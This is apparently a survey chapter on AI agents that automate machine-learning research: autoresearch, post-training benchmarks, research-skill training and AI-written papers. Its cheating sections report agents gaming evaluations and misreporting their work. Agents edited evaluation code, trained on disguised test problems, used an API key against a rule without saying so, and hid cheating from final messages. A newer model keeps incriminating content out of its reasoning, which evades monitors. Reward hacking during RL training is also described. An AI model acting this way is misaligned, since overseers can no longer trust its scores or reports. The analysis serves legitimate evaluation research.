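Karpathy's autoresearch, the hill climber described earlier, works on pre-training. In each experiment, a coding agent changes a small language model's training program, trains the model for five minutes and checks its validation bits per byte. According to the newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, one processor runs about 12 experiments an hour.

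Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped (Fortune, 2026). He then applied all 20 to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. The time needed to train it to the quality of GPT-2 fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The human baseline is Karpathy's own earlier work, which he had considered fairly well tuned. The result shows that an agent can find improvements that a skilled engineer had missed. It doesn't show that an agent is better than an engineer with the same time, because no one gave a second person the same two days. At 12 experiments an hour, 700 experiments would take a single processor 58 hours. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for an H100, this would cost $145 to $175, plus the API fees.

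Only 3 per cent of the experiments led to a lasting change. A person would find that rate discouraging, but an agent can work through the failures overnight. Because all 700 experiments used the same validation data, some of the 20 lasting changes may have helped only by chance. The test on the larger model makes it unlikely that all 20 did, since chance improvements would probably not make a different model train faster, but it can't show whether all the changes contributed or only a few.

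Karpathy reported these figures himself. They are plausible, and the agents in AutoScientists also found small improvements to nanochat, but an 11 per cent gain from one run on one program is limited evidence about AI research in general.

### Cheating on PostTrainBench

In early trials with simpler instructions, the Codex agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues then stated the rules more explicitly and added a judge, a coding agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex. It reads the programs from each run and decides whether the tested agent used test data or a forbidden model.

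Even with these rules, the judge flagged 23 cases in a later round of runs, spread over five agents. The main kinds of rule-breaking that Rank and colleagues found were these:

| What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the test | MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times |
| Presented test problems as new data | Opus 4.6 changed the names of HumanEval-style functions but kept their logic and test cases |
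| Wrote data to fit the test's contents | Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for health advice and wrote examples to match |
| Used a dataset containing test problems | Opus 4.6 trained on a public coding collection that includes problems derived from HumanEval |
| Submitted another model | Kimi K2.5 handed in the official Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts had produced garbage |
| Used the API without permission | GPT-5.1 Codex Max generated training text with a key meant only for evaluation |

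Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs, and 8 of the 12 involved HumanEval. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents break the rules more because they are better at finding ways to do so, but their data support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no substantive flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored near the bottom and cheated in several ways. Opus 4.6 also ran every pairing three times and those two agents only once, so it had three times as many chances to be caught.

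Some cases were unintentional. An agent that downloads a coding collection may not know that it contains test problems, and training on data labelled "train" is an understandable mistake. Renaming functions to hide where they came from is harder to excuse.

About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate data with the API key and looked for public datasets instead. After several more hours of failed training, it used the key to generate data anyway, without mentioning the rule. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context window by then. A key that worked only for the evaluation script would have been safer than a written ban.

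Cheating is also hard to distinguish from good practice. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent studies its model's errors on particular test questions and writes training data to correct them. AutoTrainess instructs agents to read a sample of test answers after every run and build the next dataset around the failures. Its rules forbid leakage, and PostTrainBench allows agents to look at the questions, so this does not clearly break the rules. But part of the gain from such scaffolds may come from fitting the model to the test questions rather than improving its ability in the subject. Basing the final score on separate questions that the agent never sees would show whether it does.

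Later models still cheat on related tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reach impossibly good scores on machine-learning problems. OpenAI reports that the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get round the checks it expected. It often omitted the cheating from its final message or played it down, even though its private reasoning called it cheating. A judge that reads only the final message would miss such cases, and a judge that reads only the code might also miss them.

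Monitors that could read the model's reasoning remained effective for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this safeguard may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra, a newer model, is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra may cheat less but be harder to catch when it does.

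### From small models to the frontier

The largest model in these experiments has about 4 billion parameters and fits on one processor. Companies train their leading models on many thousands of processors for weeks or months. OpenAI says that success on its NanoGPT test does not demonstrate the ability to design, test in advance and operate a pre-training run of that size.

The most important difference is how long a failed experiment takes. Autoresearch works because it can test a bad idea in five minutes, and it discarded 97 per cent of its ideas. Nobody can try 700 versions of a training run that lasts for months. Researchers have to choose small experiments that predict the results of the large run, and agents on MLS-Bench were mostly bad at this. The move from 12 layers to 24 is encouraging, but both models are tiny, and a learning rate or network design that helps a small model can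 be useless or harmful for a large one.

Large training runs also bring problems that don't arise on a single processor. Engineers have to divide the model among machines, keep the machines synchronized and continue training when some of them fail. None of the tests in this section measures that work directly.

Small models have another advantage in post-training because they can learn from the outputs of larger ones. An agent can download examples that a much stronger model wrote and train a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate them. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so it has to rely more on methods such as reinforcement learning, which agents on PostTrainBench seldom used.

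A leading model must also be good at many things, so a company has to find out whether training it to do better at mathematics has made it worse at writing or more willing to help with something dangerous. An agent that trained one model for all seven tests would give better evidence about this than 28 models that each specialize in one test.

The objection from scale is weaker for some kinds of work. Researchers test most ideas on small models before they risk a large run, so agents that speed up those tests can be useful without controlling the large run. A faster kernel for a company's own chips can save compute in every run that uses it. The bugs in OpenAI's debugging test came from the company's real experiments, so an agent that finds them is already doing some of the work those experiments require.

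## Can research skill be trained into the underlying model?

An agent that has run 700 experiments starts its next task with the same level of research skill, because the underlying model's parameters haven't changed, though its scaffold may have kept notes. Since 2025, several groups have tried to change the parameters by post-training models on machine-learning tasks. Most have used fairly small open-weight models and the same two methods that turn a base model into an assistant: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good trajectories, and reinforcement learning, in which it proposes its own experiments and is rewarded based on their results.

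### Imitating a stronger agent

The trajectories for supervised fine-tuning usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher. Suppose the teacher's script ran out of memory and the teacher responded by halving the batch size. In one training step, a program gives the student model the task and the history up to the crash, then calculates how likely the student was to respond in the same way. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, write the loss for a whole trajectory as

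loss = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *a* is the teacher's action at each step, *s* is everything that came before it, and π is the probability that the student gives to that action. A probability of 0.20 adds 1.61 to the loss. The program adjusts the student's parameters to make the action more likely, and at 0.25 the same step would add only 1.39.

Trajectories also contain text that the teacher didn't write, such as error messages. Du and colleagues, who trained a model called MLExpert for the research scaffold described earlier, count only the teacher's tokens in the loss. The student gets the error messages as input but doesn't learn to produce them.

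This kind of training takes little compute because it runs no experiments. The hard part is choosing what to imitate, since even a good agent's trajectory contains mistakes. *ML-AutoResearch* started with about 34,000 trajectories from GPT-5 and kept the 17,000 that beat the baseline and fitted into the student's context window. Du and colleagues cut off the end of a trajectory if its later submissions were clearly worse than its best one. Liu and colleagues had the teacher carry out varied combinations of ideas about data, models and training, to try to keep the student from learning only one approach.

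*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) tested how much the selection of training trajectories matters. One filter removed trajectories in which the agent showed bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without reading any failed answers. A second removed trajectories that didn't improve the target score. On PostTrainBench Lite, the student model scored 30.7 with only the first filter, 26.1 with only the second and 53.3 with both. More than half of the gain from adding the second filter to the first came from function calling, so the effect may be less general than it looks.

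Imitation also fails on tasks that the teacher does badly. The teachers rarely improved a model's score on difficult mathematics, so the filters removed most of the mathematics trajectories, and the student scored zero on the three competition-mathematics tasks.

### Learning from executed experiments

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts from the same starting point. The model receives a Kaggle competition, a current script and the history of earlier attempts. It writes eight new scripts, and the system runs them all.

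A script that would rank *p*th among *N* people gets the score *s* = 1 − *p*/*N*. Its reward is

(1 − α)*s* + α × max(0, (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀))

where *s*₀ is the score of the script it set out to improve and α is 0.3. The first part rewards a good result, and the second rewards progress over the earlier script. A script that crashes or gives no valid predictions gets 0. The program then converts each reward into an advantage:

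advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The example below uses four scripts instead of eight, with invented scores and an *s*₀ of 0.60.

| Result | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | none | 0 | −1.46 |
| Worse than before | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Same as before | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Better than before | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.35 |

The update makes the tokens of the last two scripts more likely and those of the first two less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The third script becomes slightly more likely even though it achieved nothing, because two others did worse. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving too far from the original model keep one lucky batch from having too much influence.

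### Slow experiments, failures and uneven scores

The main obstacle is time. Cai and colleagues use 64 scripts for each update. If each script were replaced by a complete 12-hour attempt at a competition, a single update would need 768 hours of processor time. Liu and colleagues therefore train on one step at a time. They take starting points from trajectories produced in advance by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and the model being trained chooses only the next action. This is much faster, but the model practises on situations that another agent reached, which may differ from the ones its own mistakes create.

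Cai and colleagues solve this by giving the student its own scripts as new exercises, with crashed scripts to debug and working ones to improve. Training took two days, with 80 consumer graphics processors running the experiments. It consisted of 400 updates of 64 scripts each, so if each script used one processor, the average script ran for at most nine minutes. The model therefore learned from much shorter experiments than it could run in a 12-hour test.

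Failure causes a different problem. If all eight scripts crash, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The same happens if all eight do equally well. Cai and colleagues prefer starting points with a high value of

standard deviation of rewards × (1 − average reward)

The example above has a value of about 0.16, and a group of crashes has zero. Without this selection, the trained model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite was 42.7 per cent instead of 51.5. Ordinary GRPO, with neither the selection nor the reuse of earlier scripts, reached 34.9.

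In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) give a model partial credit during training for programs that fail. A separate, unchanging copy of the model inserts print statements that show when a program has imported its libraries, loaded the data, built a model, trained it and made predictions. A complete failure gets −10 and each milestone adds 0.1, so a program that fails while loading data might get −9.9, and one that fails only when saving its predictions might get −9.5. A working program gets its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. The partial credit is tiny by comparison, but it gives the model something to learn from before it has written a working program.

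Scores also need a common scale, since one task may measure accuracy and another an error in dollars. For a successful change to the code, Liu and colleagues use the reward

(new score − old score) / (best human score − baseline score)

Suppose the baseline accuracy is 0.50 and the best human accuracy is 0.90. Raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74 then earns 0.1. Lowering a loss from 3.0 to 2.8 also earns 0.1 if the baseline is 4.0 and the best human result is 2.0. Errors get −1, and harmless actions that don't edit the code get 0. The ranks that Cai and colleagues use don't need a baseline, but as with other Kaggle rankings, a small change in score can change the rank a lot when many teams' scores are close.

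### Fast experiments return first

When many experiments run in parallel, the quick ones produce results sooner and can dominate the updates. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of results from a type of experiment *x* in a period *T* as

*n*ₓ ≈ π(*x*) × *T* / Δ*t*ₓ

where π(*x*) is the probability that the model chooses *x* and Δ*t*ₓ is how long it takes. If a one-minute experiment and a ten-minute experiment are equally likely, 1,000 minutes give about 500 results from the first and 50 from the second. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the experiment's duration:

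update = Δ*t* × advantage × gradient of log π(*a* | *s*)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. After weighting, both types contribute equally, since 500 × 1 = 50 × 10.

In a competition about requests for free pizza, the model without this correction settled on a simple linear method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. With the correction, it also found gradient boosting, which takes longer but scores higher. Running times still fell during training, so the correction didn't remove the preference for speed.

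The formula assumes that both types of experiment get equal processor time. If each processor instead picks a new experiment at random whenever it finishes one, it will eventually run as many slow experiments as fast ones. The bias would then come mainly from time limits and from updates made before the slow results arrive, and full duration weighting could overcorrect.

A later method, from *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026), subtracts a time penalty from each action's reward. The penalty is the action's duration multiplied by an estimate of how much reward the agent earns per unit of time. At a rate of 0.01 per minute, a 30-minute experiment would have to earn 0.30 more than an instant one to be equally worthwhile. Duration weighting, by contrast, is meant to keep training from being biased against slow experiments.

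### Deciding which step earned the reward

A training run may follow a dozen decisions about data, code and settings, and its score doesn't show which of them helped. Training on single steps avoids the problem but doesn't teach the model to plan a long project. Du and colleagues use an intermediate unit, the window, which contains everything the model does between one experiment's result and the next. All decisions in a window share a reward:

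| Outcome of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's code causes an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid result below the medal threshold | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 |
| Gold medal | 2.0 |

After the first valid result, each later one earns a reward of 0.2 if it beats the previous valid result and loses 0.2 if it is worse. A useless decision still gets the same reward as a good one in the same window, but the reward no longer spreads over a whole attempt, which can last up to 3,000 steps.

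Because training can use each window as soon as its experiment ends, the model may change several times during one attempt. Du and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio between its probabilities under the version that wrote it and the version about to be updated. They ignore tokens whose ratio is below 0.2 or above 4.

Training with windows raised a fine-tuned model's medal rate from 62.1 to 72.7 per cent. Two standard methods that reward whole attempts did not help. The rate was 56.1 per cent after GRPO and 60.6 per cent after the other method, though the uncertainty in these results is too large to show that either did harm. GRPO also spent 88 per cent of its time waiting for experiments, compared with 39 per cent for training with windows.

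### Where the training tasks come from

Training needs many more tasks than a benchmark does. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) turns Kaggle competitions into interactive environments where researchers can collect trajectories for either training method. MLE-bench also uses Kaggle competitions, so Cai and colleagues removed 68 that appear in both, which left 134. Du and colleagues also used 134 MLE-Dojo tasks and built another 154 from Kaggle's archive. Their agents wrote the data preparation and scoring code, and people reviewed the last 160 candidates and rejected six.

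*ML-AutoResearch* uses GPT-5 to create tasks rather than taking them from existing competitions. GPT-5 proposes a research topic, finds a real dataset for it, and writes starter code and an evaluator. It then attempts the task itself, and if something breaks, it repairs the code or rewrites it from scratch. Of 1,000 topics, 555 became working environments. GPT-5 beat its own baseline at least once on 360 of these. It never produced a valid solution on 72, some of which may be faulty rather than hard.

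Each of the 281 tasks in RSI-Dojo involves post-training a language model for a particular test. Gao and colleagues took the tests from papers at seven conferences and from Inspect AI, an evaluation platform. They kept a test only if the scores of GPT-5-mini and a 4-billion-parameter base model differed by at least 10 points, because a test on which the two score about the same is unlikely to show whether training worked.

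All of these tasks have a numerical score, because neither the filters nor reinforcement learning would work without one.

### What training achieved

The table compares each model before and after training. The models with 30 and 35 billion parameters use about 3 billion for each token, so running them takes little compute.

| Study | Model (parameters) | Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
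| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3 (30 billion) | Reinforcement learning | MLE-bench Lite, medal rate | 27.3% | 51.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | Both | MLE-bench Lite, medal rate | 37.9% | 72.7% |
| *ML-AutoResearch* | Qwen3 (14 billion) | Fine-tuning | MLAgentBench, normalised score | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | Fine-tuning | PostTrainBench | 7.7% | 16.5% |
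| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | Fine-tuning | PostTrainBench | 13.1% | 30.0% |

The two studies on MLE-bench Lite differ in which method contributed more. Du and colleagues got 24 of the 35 points from fine-tuning and the rest from reinforcement learning, while Cai and colleagues got only 9 points from fine-tuning and 24 from reinforcement learning. Much of this difference probably comes from the source of the fine-tuning examples. Du and colleagues used trajectories from much larger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, while Cai and colleagues used examples from their own small model's reinforcement-learning run.

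Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only nine tasks. They report that it outperformed an agent running on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 across three of those tasks and ten new ones, and was comparable to agents running on GPT-5.

Yang and colleagues trained an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, and report that it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in AIDE by an average of 22 per cent on 12 Kaggle tasks. They trained a separate copy for each task, for one to three days on eight processors, so no copy was tested on a task it hadn't trained on. They also used the test score as the reward, while Claude had no access to its test scores, and they reported the best of 128 final programs. The result shows that reinforcement learning can search hard for a solution to one problem, but it doesn't show that the model became a better researcher.

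Much of what the models learned from training was how to work reliably. Before training, Gao and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model completed at least one training run in 15 of PostTrainBench's 28 tasks, and afterwards it did so in all 28. Cai and colleagues' model needed 18.5 steps on average to reach a valid submission before training and 3.7 afterwards. In *ML-AutoResearch*, untrained models often got stuck repeating edits that had no effect. The trained models mostly escaped these loops, and their most common failure was submitting results in the wrong format.

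Some gains came from changing the approach instead of only adjusting the settings. In a competition to recognise birds from sound recordings, MLExpert began with decision trees and scored 0.58. It replaced them with features from a pre-trained audio network, then fine-tuned a different network and averaged several versions of it, reaching 0.964. The version without reinforcement learning started at 0.60 and ended at 0.88. This is one chosen example, and the techniques are all standard.

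### New tasks and other scaffolds

Doing well on new Kaggle competitions after training on old ones is useful but fairly weak evidence of transfer. Du and colleagues also tested MLExpert on other kinds of work. On 12 MLS-Bench tasks, which require better methods rather than better settings, its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43. It improved on ten tasks, but four of them account for about 87 per cent of the total gain. On ten NatureBench tasks, it beat the published result by more than 10 per cent on five, while the untrained model did so on none. This comparison comes from a single run per task.

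In another test, MLExpert and the untrained model each had to write a scaffold to help a small, fixed model solve competition mathematics problems. With MLExpert's scaffold, the small model solved 43.7 per cent of problems from years not used for development. It solved 23.3 per cent with the untrained model's scaffold and 20.0 per cent in a single attempt without one. Kaggle competitions involve nothing like this task, so the result is better evidence than the medal rates are that MLExpert learned something general about improving a program through experiments.

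The evidence from *ML-AutoResearch* is mixed. Its reported gains of 5.7 to 9.1 per cent on MLGym are in AUP, a score that depends on which agents are compared. If each model and its trained version were in the same comparison, these gains would mean that typical results improved by about 13 to 21 per cent. Only 6 of the 555 generated tasks were even moderately similar to a test task, but the agents trained in the same interface that MLGym uses, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with it. MLAgentBench is a better check because its code and evaluators are different. Scores rose there too, but they varied widely from run to run.

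It is less clear how new the test tasks were for RSI-Dojo. Gao and colleagues describe several filters for their 281 training tasks, but none that checks for overlap with PostTrainBench's seven target tests. They attribute the model's good results in school arithmetic, science and health advice to the large share of mathematics, question-answering and medical tasks in training. The model did worst where the training trajectories contained few useful examples.

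The gains from training also carried over to a different scaffold, at least for MLExpert. It earned medals in 69.7 per cent of competitions in Claude Code, compared with 72.7 per cent in the scaffold it was trained in. The untrained model earned medals in 42.4 per cent in Claude Code, so MLExpert kept most of its improvement. It would have lost much more if it had only memorised the commands of one scaffold.

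### Competition from stronger general models

The advantage of a trained small model may not last, because general models keep improving. Qwen3.6, the starting point for MLExpert, is newer than the model Cai and colleagues trained and about the same size. Before further training, it earned medals in 37.9 per cent of the Lite competitions, compared with 27.3 per cent for the older model before training and 51.5 per cent after. The scaffolds differed, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model doesn't seem to have made the training unnecessary.

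Much larger models are harder to beat. Cai and colleagues' model scored below GPT-5.2 (56.1 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.6 per cent). MLExpert is one competition behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold, a gap too small to show which is better. On PostTrainBench, the trained 35-billion-parameter model was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4 per cent without RSI-Dojo training. For someone who can use the best general model, these trained models are therefore attractive mainly because they cost less to run.

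None of these studies trained a frontier model, so they can't show how much one would gain. Within the range they tested, larger models often gained more, but not always. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the larger model gained about twice as many points as the smaller one. On MLAgentBench, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 0.10 and a 14-billion one by 0.29. On MLGym, however, the 8-billion-parameter model gained the most, at 9.1 per cent, while the 14-billion one gained 5.9 per cent. The strongest general models also start from higher scores, so they have less room to improve on the same tests. Their developers may already train them on similar tasks, in which case part of what looks like general progress comes from this same kind of training.

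The strongest model also has no stronger teacher to imitate, so it would have to learn from its own experiments, as Cai and colleagues' model did, or from a selection of its own best attempts. Gao and colleagues' results give the second option some support. They report that their student matched GLM-5.2 on PostTrainBench even though its teachers were weaker than GLM-5.2, possibly because it imitated only the teachers' successes. But they have used the trained model only to improve smaller models, not a successor of itself.

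### Learning to cheat

Training a model on scores can fail to make it a better researcher, even when the reward seems plausible and the model doesn't cheat. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only a script's rank, with no extra credit for progress, the medal rate after 200 updates was 19.7 per cent, lower than before training. The drop may be partly chance, because there were so few competitions.

Yang and colleagues observed something closer to reward hacking. In one task, the agent had to pick out the words in a tweet that express its sentiment, and was scored on how much its choice overlapped with a human's. During training, the agent settled on a program that contained the overlap formula and searched each test tweet for the best phrase, without training a model. The program may not have broken any rule, but it defeated the purpose of a machine-learning task.

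The partial credit in the same study could also encourage cheating, since a program could print "loaded data" without loading anything. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues have a separate copy of the model insert the print statements. But a program that printed the expected words itself would presumably still get credit, because the reward depends on finding those words in the output.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar weakness when researchers select trajectories by score. Suppose 5 per cent of a teacher's attempts cheat and always succeed, while 20 per cent of the honest attempts succeed. If researchers keep only the successful attempts, 21 per cent of the training examples will show cheating. A judge that catches half of the cheats would reduce this to 12 per cent, still more than twice the original rate. Gao and colleagues remove trajectories that they detect as cheating, but the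 student still trains on any they miss.

Some of the results are reassuring, because a model that had learned only to exploit its training graders wouldn't earn more medals on hidden test data, write better scaffolds for unseen mathematics problems or do well in Claude Code. But a general habit of looking for weaknesses in a grader could carry over to new tasks, as debugging skill does, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased this kind of exploitation. Cai, Du, Gao and their colleagues compare scores before and after training, but not rates of cheating. Giving both versions of a model the same tasks, with a known flaw in each grader, would show whether training had made it more likely to exploit such flaws.

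## What happens when the research question has no score to optimise?

An agent that is post-training a model towards a fixed metric can try a change, check the score and keep whatever helps. An agent asked why a learning-rate schedule works has no score to show whether it is getting closer to an answer. It has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and notice when an approach has failed. Grading is also harder, because graders can't base a rubric on a published result as they can for replication.

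### Two AI-written papers that passed peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that wrote the three workshop submissions mentioned earlier. The system builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments and then removes parts one at a time to see which matter. A language model picks the most promising experiment by looking at measurements, training curves and plots, whereas AIDE picks the next script by its score.

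The workshop was part of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and invited papers on negative and unexpected results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three AI papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

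That paper tested whether penalising large changes between the embeddings of successive tokens during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty didn't help on synthetic arithmetic expressions, and the paper reported this, which suited a workshop on negative results.

Nobody edited the code, results or text, but the researchers selected heavily from what the system produced. It proposed about twenty ideas based on the workshop's theme, and about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to favour practical applications. The researchers picked three ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They wanted to see whether the system could get at least one paper through review, so the result doesn't give a success rate. The test also wasn't very demanding. If each paper independently had a 35 per cent chance of acceptance,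 half the workshop's usual rate, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of at least one getting in.

When Yamada and colleagues inspected the accepted paper's code, they found an overlap of about 57 per cent between the training and test sets. One caption described the validation loss incorrectly, and one figure contradicted a claim in the text. The team also worried that readers would think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory, when it applied to the input embeddings. At least one reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, seems to have made this mistake, because the review describes the method as penalising changes in the hidden state. Another reviewer gave it a 6 with a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

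Zochi, a research agent from the company Intology, passed a harder test when its paper on jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules) was accepted to the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about a fifth (ACL, 2025). Workshops had already accepted an earlier version of the paper. According to Intology's announcement, *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, people supplied only the research area. A longer excerpt in the forum post *zochi publishes a paper* limits human help to figures, citation formatting and minor fixes. But Kirgis and colleagues report that people also took part in the internal review and the rebuttal. A rebuttal is the written reply to reviewers' objections and can change their minds, so this help went beyond formatting.

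Blind review has an advantage, because reviewers who don't know that a machine wrote a paper can't mark it down for that. An acceptance shows that the paper persuaded a few readers who had limited time, but it is much weaker evidence that the claims are true. NeurIPS, for example, doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues conclude from the two NeurIPS experiments described earlier that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

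An acceptance also doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Generating papers costs little, so a developer could submit dozens and announce only the ones that were accepted. Originality is also hard to judge, because only 38 per cent of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with any account of how someone had checked that the ideas were new.

### Six days on an unpublished question

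In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a paper's authors grade an agent's attempt at their own research question. Both papers were unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026.

The Personas question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The TabPFN question, from a team at the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, and whose accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects such a drop without knowing the correct answers, and show why these models in particular make the design possible.

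Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 of API credit, separate GPU credit, a virtual machine and full access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any point and delegate work to sub-agents. One sub-agent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too soon, so the instructions reserved the first 48 hours for exploration unless a sub-agent judged that the agent had explored enough.

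People stepped in to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the original 120-hour deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. Otherwise the agents managed the engineering alone, running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented machines that kept crashing. This was better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

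The finished papers were much less impressive.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The very low scores and the reasons for them are more informative than the two rejections themselves, because leading machine-learning conferences reject 70 to 80 per cent of submissions. The reviewer of the Personas paper did consider one finding significant: a model can take on the style of a misaligned model without giving misaligned answers.

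### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the logs. The first is poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The Personas agent chose five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) with no principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a matching list. The reviewer called this potentially circular, since a model may pick up the vocabulary and little else. The results also didn't hold when the agent went from five traits to ten.

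The agents were also uncreative when an experiment failed. They mostly made smaller claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the test or looked at the question differently. David Africa, one of the Personas authors, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one. The paper had so many qualifications that the agent's own reviewer complained about "a 40-line hedged block".

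The agents rarely went back and started again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, largely on the basis of data it had altered artificially. With more than 100 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result instead of looking for a seventh approach. The reviewer compared this to "proof by example", because the agent had concluded from a few failed signals that none could work. The set-up may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had failed.

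The agents managed their resources badly. The Personas run used just over a third of its API credit and the TabPFN run about 40 per cent, although both papers were still failing their own reviews. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour because the models learned from text about people.

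Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool. The agents had acknowledged the exploration rules early on, but a scaffold that compresses old messages during a six-day run can easily lose such details.

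These categories overlap. For example, stopping exploration after five hours could count as poor judgement, poor use of time or a forgotten instruction. The study's coauthors also disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they couldn't let go of an early belief.

### Good criticism, poor revisions

The AI reviews found many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The sub-agent didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It pointed out that failing with "six hand-designed statistics" didn't rule out an advantage from looking inside a TabPFN model, which was also the human reviewer's main objection. It also criticised the hand-picked traits in the Personas paper.

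The agents read these comments but gave a fatal weakness in the data similar weight to the many minor complaints listed with it. They could deal with almost any comment by adding a caveat or narrowing a claim, which made the papers more accurate but no more useful. They kept doing this until they could describe the paper as honest.

The verdicts were also too mild. The sub-agent mostly returned a "weak reject", which suggests a few more repairs might be enough, while the original authors rejected the papers outright. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other tools were far more critical, but both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports.

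Kirgis and colleagues think AI reviewers might eventually be good enough to provide a reward for training research agents. We can't tell from these two runs, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

### How far two papers can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers chose both. The human reviewers weren't blind, and one member of the core research team co-wrote the TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself at a runaway pace.

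Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because most of the objections can be checked. Anyone can count the pages or see that the main text of the Personas paper has no graphs of its results. The AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing on their training runs, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days. The evaluations show that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not how a competent person would have done under the same limits.

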